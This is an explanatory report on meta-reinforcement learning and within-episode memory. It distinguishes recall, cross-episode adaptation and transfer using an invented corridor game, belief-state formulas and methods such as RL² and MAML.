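# Meta-reinforcement learning and within-episode memory: how they differ and how to test each

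## Background: tasks, episodes and two loops of learning

Meta-reinforcement learning methods train an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from little experience. Within-episode memory is the narrower ability to use something observed earlier in the same attempt at a task. Both let the past affect what the agent does now, and researchers have often called both "memory". In *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) found that researchers used the word for dependencies inside a fixed window of recent steps, for information from outside that window, and for adaptation to new environments. They warn that using one word for all three leads to wrong conclusions. For instance, an agent may seem to have long-term memory only because it could pass the test while the relevant event was still in its window.

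### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards. The agent is whatever learns and makes the decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step the agent receives a state, a description of the present situation, and chooses an action. The environment then returns the next state and a number called the reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, gives the example of a robot in a maze that receives −1 for every step before it escapes, so the quickest way out gives the highest total reward.

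A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It assigns to each state a probability for each possible action. An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting state to an end, after which the environment resets. The textbook's chapter on the subject, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, adds that each episode begins independently of how the last one ended: a lost game of chess does not leave the next game short of a rook. The return, G, is the total reward of an episode, and many methods give later rewards less weight through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

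G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Learning, in this setting, means changing the policy so that the expected return goes up.

A state, in the strict sense, includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Problems that meet this condition are called Markov decision processes, and in them an agent that knows its policy needs no memory, since the current state is enough. Real agents often face partially observable tasks, in which the current observation does not reveal everything that matters for the best action, as when a robot comes to a door that looks like every other door in the building. For such tasks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several remedies, including memory, recurrent networks (which pass an internal state from one step to the next) and explicit estimates of what the agent cannot see.

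### Tasks and trials

A task is one environment with fixed rules and rewards. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a racing game. Each race is an episode. A track with a different slipperiness is a different task because the same turn of the wheel has a different effect, even though the controls and the goal are the same. The task distribution, written p(M), is the set of such tasks and the probability of encountering each one.

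The agent usually gets several attempts at a task before it moves on. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the first deep-learning methods in this field and used "trial" to mean a series of episodes in one fixed environment. Let each trial have H episodes of T steps each. The environment resets between episodes, but the task stays the same until the next trial, when a new one is drawn from the distribution.

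One of their experiments shows why the two units need separate names. The agent searched for a target in a randomly generated maze, using images as input, and the maze and the target's location stayed the same for several episodes in a row. The best plan is to explore efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target in the later ones. While exploring, the agent needs within-episode memory to keep track of where it has already looked. Going straight to the target in a later episode requires cross-episode adaptation, which is the use of earlier episodes of a trial to do better in later ones.

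### The two loops

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) introduces the field with the usual example, a robot cook sold to households. Every kitchen has its own layout and appliances, and many items are out of sight in cabinets, in drawers or on high shelves. Training the robot from scratch in the customer's home would take too long, and a robot that acts at random near a stove is dangerous. So its makers train it beforehand in many kitchens, in simulation or under supervision. There it should learn general cooking knowledge, such as how to use a stove, and a good way of finding out what is different about a new kitchen.

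The mathematics starts from the observation that a reinforcement-learning algorithm is itself a function, with data as its input and a policy as its output. People have traditionally designed that function by hand. Meta-reinforcement learning gives it adjustable parameters and lets training set them:

φ = f_θ(D)

Here D is the data of one trial so far, meaning the states, actions and rewards from all the agent's episodes on the task. The policy the agent follows on this task has parameters φ, and the learning procedure f_θ has its own lasting parameters, θ. The inner loop uses f_θ to compute φ from D, while the outer loop searches for a good θ.

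In each training trial, the robot cook is given a kitchen drawn from the distribution and cooks there for H episodes. As D grows, f_θ uses it to compute new values of φ, at every step in some methods and less often in others. At the end of the trial, the outer loop uses the returns to adjust θ. In the next kitchen, D starts empty again and φ returns to its starting value, but θ keeps the adjustments from earlier kitchens. Once the robot is in a customer's home, θ no longer changes, and all further learning happens through changes to φ.

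The outer loop needs a number to maximise. In the form that Beck and colleagues give, with the episodes of a trial numbered from 1 to H, it is

J(θ) = 𝔼[G_{E+1} + G_{E+2} + … + G_H]

where 𝔼 is the average over tasks drawn from p(M) and over chance events within each trial, and E is the number of opening episodes that do not count. If E is zero, the robot must produce decent meals from the first evening and learn the kitchen along the way. If E is larger, it can spend its first episodes opening cupboards. The choice of E therefore affects what kind of exploration the agent learns, and Beck and colleagues note that a free period encourages more risk-taking.

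A simpler plan would be to train the robot in a single kitchen and then continue training in the customer's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this kind of transfer learning as the limiting case of meta-learning, with just one base task. Beck and colleagues object that the first phase of this plan takes no account of the learning that follows. In the two-loop scheme, the outer loop optimises θ for the robot's performance after it has adapted, so training takes the later learning into account.

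Meta-training takes much more data than ordinary training, and a learning procedure fitted to one family of tasks may do worse on tasks outside it. It is therefore worthwhile when new tasks of a familiar kind come up often or when early mistakes have serious consequences. In 2023, Beck and colleagues described the robot cook as still an aspiration. Robots trained this way did more limited tasks, such as handling objects and walking.

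Terms and symbols differ from paper to paper. Beck and colleagues also call a trial a "lifetime", and *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (2023) calls the data from one trial a "meta-episode". Duan and colleagues write n for H. The survey by Beck and colleagues uses K, the "shot", for what is called E above, whereas Cherepanov and colleagues use K for the number of past steps an agent can process at once. Hoppmann and Scholz swap the two Greek letters, using φ for the lasting knowledge and θ for the result of adaptation.

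### Why adaptation looks like memory

In *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) distinguish two ways of defining a task, which they regard as complementary. A task can be a separate environment with its own fixed rules, as above. Alternatively, there is one large environment, and the task is a part of its state that the agent cannot observe and must form beliefs about.

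On the second view, which Beck and colleagues set out formally, an entire trial is one long episode of a partially observable problem in which the identity of the task is hidden. The cook sees the counter in front of it but not which of the possible kitchens it is in, and has to work that out from its actions and their results. The best policy therefore depends on the whole history of the trial, or on a summary that keeps everything relevant. An agent with a sufficiently general memory can in principle carry out such a policy without a special mechanism for adaptation.

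The confusion over the word "memory" is understandable, because adaptation to a task is mathematically memory of a particular kind of hidden fact. This kind of fact differs from others in how long it stays true. For example, the location of the cutlery drawer stays the same for the whole trial, while the fact that the soup already has salt in it holds only until the end of the episode.

### The corridor game

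A small invented game helps distinguish these parts. In each episode, an agent enters a corridor with a light at the entrance that is randomly set to red or green with equal probability. The agent can see the light only at the entrance. Ten steps later, it must turn left or right. A correct turn earns 1 and a wrong turn earns nothing.

Each trial uses one of two rules linking colour to side. Under one rule, red means left and green means right, and the other rule reverses this. The rule is chosen at random, with equal probability, at the start of each trial and holds for all three of the trial's episodes (H = 3). The agent is not told which rule applies.

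Suppose that in the first episode the light is red, the agent turns left, and it earns 1. Then red means left for the rest of this trial. If it had earned nothing, the other rule would apply, so a wrong guess is as informative as a right one. But the agent can infer the rule only if it still has the colour, the turn and the reward to combine. In the second episode the light may be green. To choose the correct turn, the agent then needs both the new colour, which it must remember for ten steps, and the rule, which it must carry over from the first episode. Needing both affects the agent's scores in a way that later lets a tester tell the two abilities apart.

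In Beck and colleagues' terms, the game is a "meta-POMDP" (POMDP stands for "partially observable Markov decision process"), a problem in which only part of what is hidden, here the rule but not the colour, stays constant throughout a trial. One limitation of this example is that its distribution contains only two tasks. An agent that has trained for any length of time has seen both, so the game can show recall and adaptation but not how an agent handles a task it has never seen.

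### Three spans of memory

An agent can carry information across the steps of one episode, across the episodes of one trial, and from some tasks to others. The outer loop produces the third kind, cross-task transfer, in which the agent applies what it learned from training on other tasks to a new task.

| Span | Usual store | Usually cleared | In the corridor game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of one episode | Activations or context | At the end of the episode or trial | The colour of the light |
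| Episodes of one trial | State carried over resets | At the end of the trial | Which rule is in force |
| Different tasks | Trained weights | Not cleared | That the light matters, and that a rule lasts three episodes |

Activations are the temporary values inside a network as it runs. In a recurrent network, they include a hidden state, which summarizes the past. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, instead directly reads a stretch of past steps, called its context. Weights are the network's lasting parameters, which training adjusts slowly.

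These are design conventions, and they have exceptions. Some training methods adapt to a new task by temporarily changing the network's weights, and some language-model agents keep written notes outside the network. A bigger problem for testers is that the same memory often holds information both within an episode and across episodes. In Duan and colleagues' method, the hidden state carries over between episodes and resets only at the end of the trial. In the corridor game, such an agent would keep both the colour and the rule in its hidden state. Duan and colleagues also tried networks that reset part of the hidden state at every episode, but found no improvement. A tester therefore can't tell what an agent uses its hidden state or long context for just from knowing that it has one.

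### Declarative and procedural memory

Papers on agent memory also borrow the terms declarative and procedural memory from psychology. Declarative memory is memory for facts and events, which people show by recollecting them, while procedural memory is memory for skills such as riding a bicycle, which people show by performing better. The distinction owes much to H.M., a patient who forgot new events almost at once after surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes to relieve his epilepsy. Squire (2009), in *Memory and Brain Systems*, recounts how later work found that only declarative memory was impaired in H.M. and similar patients. Over three days, H.M. got better at tracing a star seen in a mirror, though he never remembered having done it before. However, *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that H.M. received spoken instructions each time and used them, so his improvement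 does not show that skill works without knowledge.

Machine learning uses these terms even more loosely. Cherepanov and colleagues, who base a formal classification of tasks on them, call recall within a single episode declarative and anything carried across episodes or environments procedural. By that definition, "red means left" is procedural once the agent carries it into a second episode, though a psychologist would call it a fact. For language-model agents, *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) defines procedural memory as long-term memory of how to perform tasks, and describes a recent move to store it as explicit skills that people can read and agents can share. A claim about an agent's "procedural memory" may therefore refer to trained weights, a hidden state or a text file, so it helps to check which before comparing it with another claim.

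## Deciding whether a task needs recall, adaptation or both

A designer can usually tell which kind of memory a task needs from its rules, before training any agent. The designer needs to know what is hidden from the agent, how long each hidden thing stays the same, and what a reset clears. In the corridor game, a reset clears the colour of the light but not the rule, so the agent must recall the colour within an episode and adapt to the rule across episodes.

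### What is hidden, and for how long

*Estimating Disentangled Belief about Hidden State and Hidden Task for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2021) sorts problems by what is hidden from the agent. In an ordinary partially observable problem, only the state is hidden. In a "meta-MDP", the agent sees the state but does not know which task it is in. In a meta-POMDP, such as the corridor game, both are hidden, and a reset redraws only the state.

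Two thought experiments help to show whether a task needs recall, adaptation or both. First, suppose the agent knows from the start which task it is in. If it would still have to remember something, the task needs recall. For example, an agent that knows red means left still has to remember, ten steps later, that the light was red. Next, suppose the agent can see the full state at every step but does not know which task it is in. If its earlier episodes would still help it, the task needs adaptation. For example, even with the light in view at the junction, the agent would still have to learn from its first reward that red means left.

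The hidden rule also has to vary between corridors. If red always meant left, the agent would learn that rule in its weights during training and have nothing to find out during a trial.

Papers use "episode" and "trial" differently, which matters when comparing how long they say a task stays fixed. *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov, 2021) compares branches of reinforcement learning by whether the hidden part of the state stays constant within an episode. It stays constant in meta-reinforcement learning but often changes in what the paper calls "standard" partially observable problems. For meta-reinforcement learning, however, the paper's "episode" is the whole period in which the task is fixed, which this report calls a trial. *AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) uses "trial" for a single attempt, which this report calls an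 episode. In this report's terms, *AMAGO* treats a problem as zero-shot generalization if the environment redraws its hidden parameters after every episode, so that the agent must do well on its only attempt. If the parameters hold for several episodes, the problem is meta-reinforcement learning.

A task may change in the middle of a trial. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that face such changes. Old evidence can mislead these agents, but it can become useful again if an earlier rule returns, so Run and Ding judge each item in the agent's context by whether it improves current decisions, regardless of its age. If the corridor rule could flip without warning, an agent that remembered the first episode perfectly would also have to detect when that episode no longer applied.

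### Counting environments and episodes

Cherepanov and colleagues offer a more formal scheme with two classes of task. "Memory decision-making" covers partially observable tasks in which the agent tries to maximise its return in one environment and bases each action on the history of the current episode. Meta-reinforcement learning covers tasks in which the agent draws on other environments or on earlier episodes. The test is a product of two counts, the number of environments and the number of episodes in each:

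n_envs × n_eps = 1: memory decision-making, which requires declarative memory

n_envs × n_eps > 1: meta-reinforcement learning, which requires procedural memory

The paper defines n_envs as the number of training environments. Taken literally, the test would classify almost every agent as procedural, since even an agent that only has to recall a light trains for thousands of episodes. The test makes sense only if it counts just the environments and episodes between which the agent has to carry information. That reading fits the paper's examples, which include mazes where the agent trains for many episodes but needs only a cue from the current one.

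Meta-reinforcement learning has three forms: one environment with several episodes, several environments with one episode each, and several of both. Cherepanov and colleagues then divide each form by whether the inner task, meaning the single task the agent is solving, is partially or fully observable. If it is partially observable, the agent needs memory both to carry skills between tasks and to act well within one. They then treat the inner task as memory decision-making in its own right and classify it as short-term or long-term memory by comparing the delay with the agent's context length. If the inner task is fully observable, they hold that only the outer loop, which carries skills between tasks, needs memory.

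This last claim needs some correction, because even when the inner task is fully observable, the agent still needs memory to identify the task, though not for anything else. Beck and colleagues use a simple navigation problem in which the agent starts at the centre of a circle and the goal lies somewhere on the edge. The agent can see its own position, so it would need no memory if it knew where the goal was. Because it doesn't, in the first episode it has to remember which parts of the edge it has searched, and in later episodes it has to remember where the goal was. An agent that adapts through its hidden state or context stores this information there, and its weights hold only the general method of searching. Remembering the goal is therefore part of the inner loop described earlier.

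### A trial as one long episode

The view of adaptation as memory of a hidden fact also has a formal version, and it causes trouble for any scheme that counts episodes. Beck and colleagues build one large partially observable problem out of the whole task distribution. Its state at each step is a pair,

(M, s_t)

where M is the identity of the task, including its rules and rewards, and s_t is the ordinary state within it. The agent observes s_t, its own previous action and the previous reward, but never M. A reset redraws s_t and leaves M alone, so the large problem ends only after all HT steps of the trial.

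The agent must observe its reward because the reward function may be hidden. In the corridor game, an agent that never received its reward as an input could not learn the rule within a trial. Grigsby and colleagues also give the agent a signal that marks each reset. In their view, the need to reason about rewards, resets and the effects of actions is the only meaningful difference between adapting to an unknown environment and remembering an unseen state.

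As first described, the corridor game has two environments with three episodes in each, so the product is 6 and the game requires procedural memory. Rewriting it as one large problem leaves the lights, rewards and actions unchanged but gives it one environment and one long episode, so the product is 1 and the same game requires declarative memory. The counts are therefore meaningful only once the designer has defined an episode, and the sensible convention is to count a new one wherever the environment really resets.

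### Beliefs and histories

In a partially observable problem, an agent can keep the whole history, or it can keep a belief, which is a probability for each thing that might be hidden. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, work out the belief for tasks whose states are visible. Leaving out a factor for the starting state, it is

b_t(M) ∝ p(M) × P(s₁, r₀ | s₀, a₀, M) × … × P(s_t, r_{t−1} | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, M)

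The agent starts with each task's probability in the distribution and multiplies it by how well that task predicts each new state and reward. This gives the agent a belief about which task it faces. When states are visible, the agent can act optimally using only the current state and this belief.

In a noisy version of the corridor game, a correct turn earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and a wrong turn earns it with probability 0.1. The agent begins with a belief of 0.5 that red means left. It sees red, turns left and earns the reward. That outcome has probability 0.9 if red means left and 0.1 if red means right, so the belief rises to 0.9. A second episode that supports the same rule raises it to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

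The light's colour is also hidden, so the agent needs a second belief. This belief goes from 0.5 to certainty when the agent sees the light, and has to stay there for ten steps. At the reset it returns to 0.5, while the belief about the rule carries over. When the tasks are themselves partially observable, the policy may need more information about the past, so Humplik and colleagues often give it a recurrent network as well as the belief about the task. If the rule might also flip between episodes with probability 0.1, a belief of 0.9 about the rule should drop to 0.82 at the reset (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

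A belief tells the agent what is likely, but not how much effort to spend on finding out more. The standard treatment of that question is the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Beck and colleagues describe how it joins the state and the belief into a "hyperstate", (s_t, b_t), and sets the reward for an action to the average over the tasks the agent still considers possible:

R⁺(s_t, b_t, a_t) = 𝔼_{M∼b_t}[R_M(s_t, a_t)]

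After each step, Bayes' rule updates the belief. The hyperstate contains everything relevant from the past, so a policy that takes it as input needs no other memory. The best such policy, called Bayes-optimal, explores only as far as exploring raises the total return. In the original corridor game without noise, it scores 0.5 on average in the first episode and 1 in each of the other two, for an average of 2.5 per trial.

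An agent gives up no reward by exploring there, since either turn reveals the rule. A robot cook looking for the stove along a curved counter, an example from Beck and colleagues, gives up more. The Bayes-optimal cook walks along the counter until it finds the stove, and if a reset interrupts the search, it resumes where it left off. Under another method, posterior sampling, the cook picks one possible position per episode and walks there as though it were certain. Run and Ding give a related formula as a description of Bayes-adaptive control, in which the agent weights the best policy for each possible task by its belief in that task. This weighting is simpler than true Bayes-optimal control and can perform worse. The best policy for a known task never takes an action purely for information, so a mixture of such policies doesn't either.

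Exact planning over hyperstates is feasible only in the simplest problems, so some methods train a network to approximate the belief. History-based methods, such as the one by Duan and colleagues, skip this step. They give a recurrent network the stream of states, actions and rewards, and train it on return alone. The history contains everything needed to compute the belief, so the hidden state can in principle learn to encode it. How well this works in practice is less certain. Beck and colleagues report that such agents may struggle to learn when good exploration takes many steps and looks quite different from good performance.

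### One architecture for both jobs

In principle, then, one general memory architecture can handle both recall and adaptation. Ni and colleagues tested this by training recurrent networks with standard reinforcement-learning algorithms in 21 environments from six earlier papers, each of which had introduced a specialised method. The environments covered ordinary partial observability, meta-reinforcement learning and other problems. On 18 of the 21, the recurrent agents learned from less data and reached higher final scores than the specialised methods. Ni and colleagues attribute much of the poor performance of recurrent agents in earlier papers to implementation. For example, giving the network extra inputs such as past rewards raised returns by up to 30%.

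Grigsby and colleagues found something similar with a transformer. They used the same design for tests of memory, generalization and adaptation, changing only the part that encodes each time step. On POPGym, a suite of memory problems, they tuned the agent on one environment, reused the settings on 38 others and got the best results at the time.

These experiments support a claim about architectures. The researchers trained separate agents for each benchmark, so the results do not show that any one trained agent can both recall and adapt. Training only on ordinary recall problems does not reward an agent for learning to carry a rule across a reset.

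Evidence also suggests that building the distinction between state and task into the agent helps. Akuzawa and colleagues designed a model with one variable for the task, which is constant throughout a trial, and another for the state, which changes at every step. In simulated control problems where both were hidden, their agent needed less training data and reached higher final scores than earlier meta-reinforcement-learning methods. One undivided memory can be enough in principle, but a designer who knows which hidden variables stay constant can make learning easier by representing them separately.

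### Two objections to the classification

Multiplying the number of environments by the number of episodes in each hides a difference that a builder needs to know. Two environments with one episode each give 2, and so does one environment with two episodes. The first case requires cross-task transfer. The agent never gets a second attempt at the same environment, so whatever helps it must be general knowledge, which most designs store in the weights. The second case allows cross-episode adaptation, because the agent can use what it found in the first episode if its memory survives the reset. If a designer clears the hidden state at every reset, the agent loses those particular facts but keeps its general knowledge. Cherepanov and colleagues list the combinations separately in their table of task types, but the single label "procedural" does not distinguish them. Reporting both counts easily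 avoids this problem.

Another problem is that the label "procedural" covers facts as well as skills. Cherepanov and colleagues explain declarative memory as the transfer of "knowledge", which for them includes facts, locations and events, and procedural memory as the transfer of "skills", meaning policies learned beforehand. The target's position in the maze of Duan and colleagues is a location, yet it counts as procedural once the agent carries it past a reset. If the agent had to visit the target twice in one long episode, with no reset in between, the same memory would be declarative.

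The best reply is that the scheme classifies tasks, not the contents of memory. Cherepanov and colleagues recommend the two counts for determining what type of memory a task requires, and a designer can read both from the task's specification. It is much harder to establish what an agent has stored. An agent that goes straight to the target might have stored the target's coordinates or only a tendency to turn left at the second junction, and an observer could not tell which from that one run.

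This reply justifies the counts but not the terms "declarative" and "procedural". If the classes depend only on where the resets fall, the terms no longer refer to facts and skills, and they will mislead readers who know them from psychology. Cherepanov and colleagues also call memory an intrinsic attribute of agents, which a label for tasks cannot establish. It is safer to keep the counts and call the abilities recall, adaptation and transfer.

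### Five tasks classified

The Passive T-Maze, one of the tests that Cherepanov and colleagues use, resembles the corridor game with a single fixed rule. The agent sees a cue at the start and must turn the right way at the end. Battleship comes from *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025). The agent fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships, and learns after each shot only whether it hit. In the table's version, the ships are in a new arrangement every game. The racing game is from Hoppmann and Scholz. Its tracks differ in how slippery they are, and in the table's version the agent races only once on each track.

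| Task | What is hidden | How long it stays fixed | Environments × episodes | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze | The cue, once passed | One episode | 1 × 1 | Recall |
| Battleship | Ship positions and earlier shots | One episode | 1 × 1 | Recall |
| Goal on a circle | Position of the goal | The trial | Many × several | Adaptation, with recall during the search |
| Corridor game | Colour and rule | Colour: one episode. Rule: the trial | 2 × 3 | Recall and adaptation |
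| Racing, one race per track | Slipperiness | The trial, which is one episode | Many × 1 | Recall, with transfer from other tracks |

Battleship and the racing game are hard to classify. If a designer treats each arrangement of ships as a separate environment, Battleship becomes many × 1 and counts as meta-reinforcement learning, although the player's problem is the same. Asking what a reset clears gives a more consistent answer. Everything hidden disappears when the game ends, so nothing specific to one game is useful in the next. In the racing game, the driver has to judge the grip in the early bends and use that judgement in the later ones. This is adaptation to a new task in the everyday sense, but it happens within one episode, so a test with one race per track cannot separate it from recall. A second race on the same track would make cross-episode adaptation possible.

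A task can also hide information and still give little reward for remembering it. Tao and colleagues propose a check they call "memory improvability", which involves training agents with different amounts of information about the state, keeping everything else as equal as possible, and seeing whether the better-informed agents clearly score higher. In Battleship, one agent sees only the result of its last shot, another sees a grid of all its hits and misses, and a third also sees the ships. An agent that learns to remember should be able to match the one with the grid. The score of the agent that sees the ships is an upper limit that memory alone may never reach.

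Some popular benchmarks fail this check. One hides either the position or the speed readings of simulated walking robots. Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents with partial readings often beat memoryless agents with full readings. Missing information cannot explain that result because the memoryless agents had all the readings, so a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence of memory.

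The same comparison works for adaptation if the extra information is the task's identity. In the corridor game without noise, an agent that remembers the colour and is told the rule can score 3 per trial. The Bayes-optimal agent, which must discover the rule, averages 2.5, and an agent that remembers the colour but never learns the rule averages 1.5. Adaptation thus adds one point per trial, which is a large enough gap for a test to detect.

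## Training an agent to learn new tasks quickly

In the corridor game, adapting earns an agent one point per trial, but the agent learns to adapt only if its training rewards it for doing so. Before meta-training, the designer must choose the task distribution, the number of episodes per trial (H), the number of opening episodes that do not count (E), the form of the inner loop and the outer-loop objective.

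### Tasks and trial length

In most work, as Beck and colleagues note, the tasks in the training distribution share their states and actions and differ only in their rewards, their starting states or the effects of actions. Training can store whatever all the tasks have in common in the agent's weights, but the agent has to learn to discover the rest during a trial.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of several levers, each with an unknown chance of paying out. In one distribution of two-lever problems, the levers' chances were unrelated. In another, they always added up to 1, so pulling either lever gave information about both. Standard bandit algorithms do not use such a link unless someone redesigns them to, but an agent can learn to use it through meta-training. However,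 an agent that has learned to rely on the link would draw false conclusions about a machine whose levers are unrelated.

The distribution also needs enough tasks that the agent cannot succeed just by recognising each one. In their maze experiment, Duan and colleagues trained on 1,000 random combinations of layout and target, and tested on another 1,000. The corridor game has only two rules, so it would not meet this requirement.

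H should match the number of attempts the agent will get once deployed. Beck and colleagues distinguish few-shot problems, where the agent has a handful of episodes, from many-shot problems, where it has hundreds or more because the new task may be too unfamiliar to learn quickly. The methods described here are mainly for few-shot problems.

### The objective

With the averages written out separately, the objective from the background section is

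J(θ) = 𝔼_{M∼p(M)} [ 𝔼_D [ G_{E+1} + G_{E+2} + … + G_H ] ]

The outer average is over tasks, and the inner average is over chance events within a trial. The formula doesn't reward exploration or learning directly. An exploratory action gets credit only through the rewards it makes possible in the scored episodes, so the choice of E changes which exploration is worth learning.

Suppose a robot cook can make a familiar dish worth 0.6 every evening, or try a recipe that is worth 1 in a quarter of kitchens and 0 in the rest. Each evening is one episode, and the recipe's value stays the same throughout a trial. If a trial has three episodes and all are scored, making the familiar dish every time gives a total of 1.8. Trying the recipe on the first evening and then keeping the better dish gives 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 1.65 on average, so the best policy never tries it. If the first evening is not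 scored (E = 1), the familiar dish gives 1.2 over the other two, while trying the recipe first gives an average of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 1.4, so the best policy tries it. A longer trial can also make trying the recipe the better choice. With E = 0, it gives the higher average total once the trial length H reaches 5 episodes.

E should therefore equal the number of practice attempts the agent will have in actual use. If it trains with practice episodes but is then used where every episode counts, it will have learned to accept losses that now matter. In the corridor game, E doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, because the first turn reveals the rule whichever way the agent goes.

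A discount factor that suits single episodes can remove most of the incentive to explore early in a long trial. Duan and colleagues discount rewards over the whole trial as one sequence. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 500 steps after an exploratory action adds less than 1% of its value to that action's return.

Even with suitable values of E and γ, exploration can be hard to learn from this objective alone. Beck and colleagues point out that the robot cook can learn to cook only once it has found the ingredients, yet it is rewarded for finding them only if a meal results. One remedy they describe, DREAM, uses two policies. The exploration policy acts in the E free episodes and is rewarded at each step for how much that step improves an estimate of the facts that matter for cooking, which exclude details such as the wall decorations. The other policy then uses the estimate to cook. DREAM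 needs a description of each task during training, and it helps little when there are no free episodes.

An agent may not learn to adapt if its training objective covers only single episodes. *LatentGym* (2026) tested this on language models with sequences of ten puzzles that shared a hidden factor, so each puzzle was like one episode of a trial. When the reward depended on the whole sequence, the model's score on a number-guessing game rose by 75% from the first puzzle to the last. After training on single puzzles, scores fell over the sequence in five of the six games, including a 61% drop in Wordle.

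### When the agent is told the task

Multi-task training also uses many tasks, but the agent receives a description of the current one as an input. In the corridor game, this description would be an extra signal giving the rule. Once trained, an agent that also remembers the colour would score the full 3 per trial without exploring, because it would get even the first episode right, which an agent that has to discover the rule can't do reliably.

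Telling the agent which task it faces makes the problem easier than meta-reinforcement learning, but it requires a good description of every task, including new ones. If the description is only an index number, a new task comes with a number the agent never saw in training. A meta-trained agent may still cope because it relies on what happens in the trial. Agents that are told the task are also useful for comparison. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, gave one agent the goal as an input and treated its score as an upper limit for the others. However, such an agent is a poor model to copy when the task requires a search, because it never has to search.

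### Forms of inner loop

Methods differ most in how the agent adapts once a trial has begun. The early methods fall into three families, which store what the agent learns about the task in different places.

| Inner loop | Where it keeps what it learns about the task | When behaviour can first change |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state (RL²) | Hidden state of the network | After one step |
| Gradient steps (MAML) | An adjusted copy of the weights | After a batch of episodes |
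| Task estimate (PEARL) | A probability estimate of a task variable | At the next episode |
| Task estimate (VariBAD) | A probability estimate of a task variable | After one step |

### RL²: learning in a recurrent state

Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues presented much the same method in separate papers in 2016. In the version by Duan and colleagues, a training trial runs as follows:

1. The training program draws a task and sets the network's hidden state to its starting value.
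2. At each step, the network receives the current state, its previous action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It combines them with its old hidden state: h_t = f_θ(s_t, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, d_{t−1}, h_{t−1}), where d is the flag.
3. The new hidden state determines the probability of each action.
4. When an episode ends, the environment resets but the hidden state carries over.
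5. After H episodes, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts θ to raise the total reward of the whole trial, and the program clears the hidden state.

Wang and colleagues, who call a whole trial an "episode", checked that the learning takes place in the hidden state. They trained a network on 20,000 two-lever machines, with 100 pulls on each, then froze its weights and gave it 300 new machines. The network lost less reward than two standard algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, it did no better than chance.

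The main attraction of RL² is how quickly it learns new tasks. Beck and colleagues imagine a cook that has to learn which objects in a kitchen are hot. Because its hidden state changes at every step, the cook can learn never to touch a hot surface twice. But it is unlikely to work out how to use a stove if no training kitchen had one, because its learning procedure comes entirely from the training tasks and isn't guaranteed to work on others.

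Long trials cause a further problem. On small random problems with ten states and five actions, the agent of Duan and colleagues earned 156.2 over 10 episodes, against 150.2 for the best hand-designed algorithm. Over 100 episodes, it earned 1,913.7 against 1,973.9. On machines with 50 levers and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, well short of the 463.7 earned by the Gittins index. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins strategy, it performed as well as that strategy. So the network could carry out a better strategy, but the outer loop had failed to find it.

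### MAML: learning in the weights

MAML, the method of Finn and colleagues, keeps an ordinary learning algorithm in the inner loop and trains only its starting point. The agent first collects some episodes, D₀, with starting weights θ. It then takes a gradient step, which moves the weights in the direction that most increases the estimated return Ĵ on this task:

φ = θ + α∇_θ Ĵ(D₀, π_θ)

The agent collects more episodes, D₁, with the adapted weights φ. The outer loop adds up the results over many tasks and moves the starting point so that the adapted policies do better:

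θ ← θ + β∇_θ Σ_M Ĵ(D₁, π_φ)

Here α and β are the step sizes. Finn and colleagues write both updates with minus signs because they minimise a loss. On a new task, the agent applies only the first update, one or more times.

Because φ depends on θ through a gradient, computing the outer update exactly requires second derivatives, which takes a lot of computation. Finn and colleagues left these out in an image-recognition test with five examples per class. Accuracy was almost the same (63.15% without them and 63.11% with them), and computation was about a third faster. Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because the starting policy also determines what D₀ contains. Beck and colleagues report that many implementations ignore this effect, so training doesn't credit the starting policy for collecting informative data. Including the effect removes the bias from the gradient estimates but makes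 them so noisy that training often does worse.

Adaptation is also slower than in RL². In most of their tests with simulated running robots, Finn and colleagues used 20 episodes of 200 steps for each gradient step, so the agent acted for 4,000 steps before its behaviour changed. It performed well after two or three updates. In return, the inner loop depends less on having seen similar tasks. A cook trained with MAML could still learn to use an unfamiliar stove, given enough data, because policy-gradient learning generally converges to at least a local optimum. That guarantee is weak, and a single update can make the policy worse.

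MAML separates adaptation from recall more cleanly than RL² does. Finn and colleagues used policies with no recurrent state, so the agent stored what it had learned about the task in its weights and had no memory of events in the current episode. In the corridor game, such a policy could not remember at the junction whether the colour was red or green, and would score 0.5 per episode however often it was updated. A recurrent policy could store the colour in its hidden state and the rule in its adapted weights.

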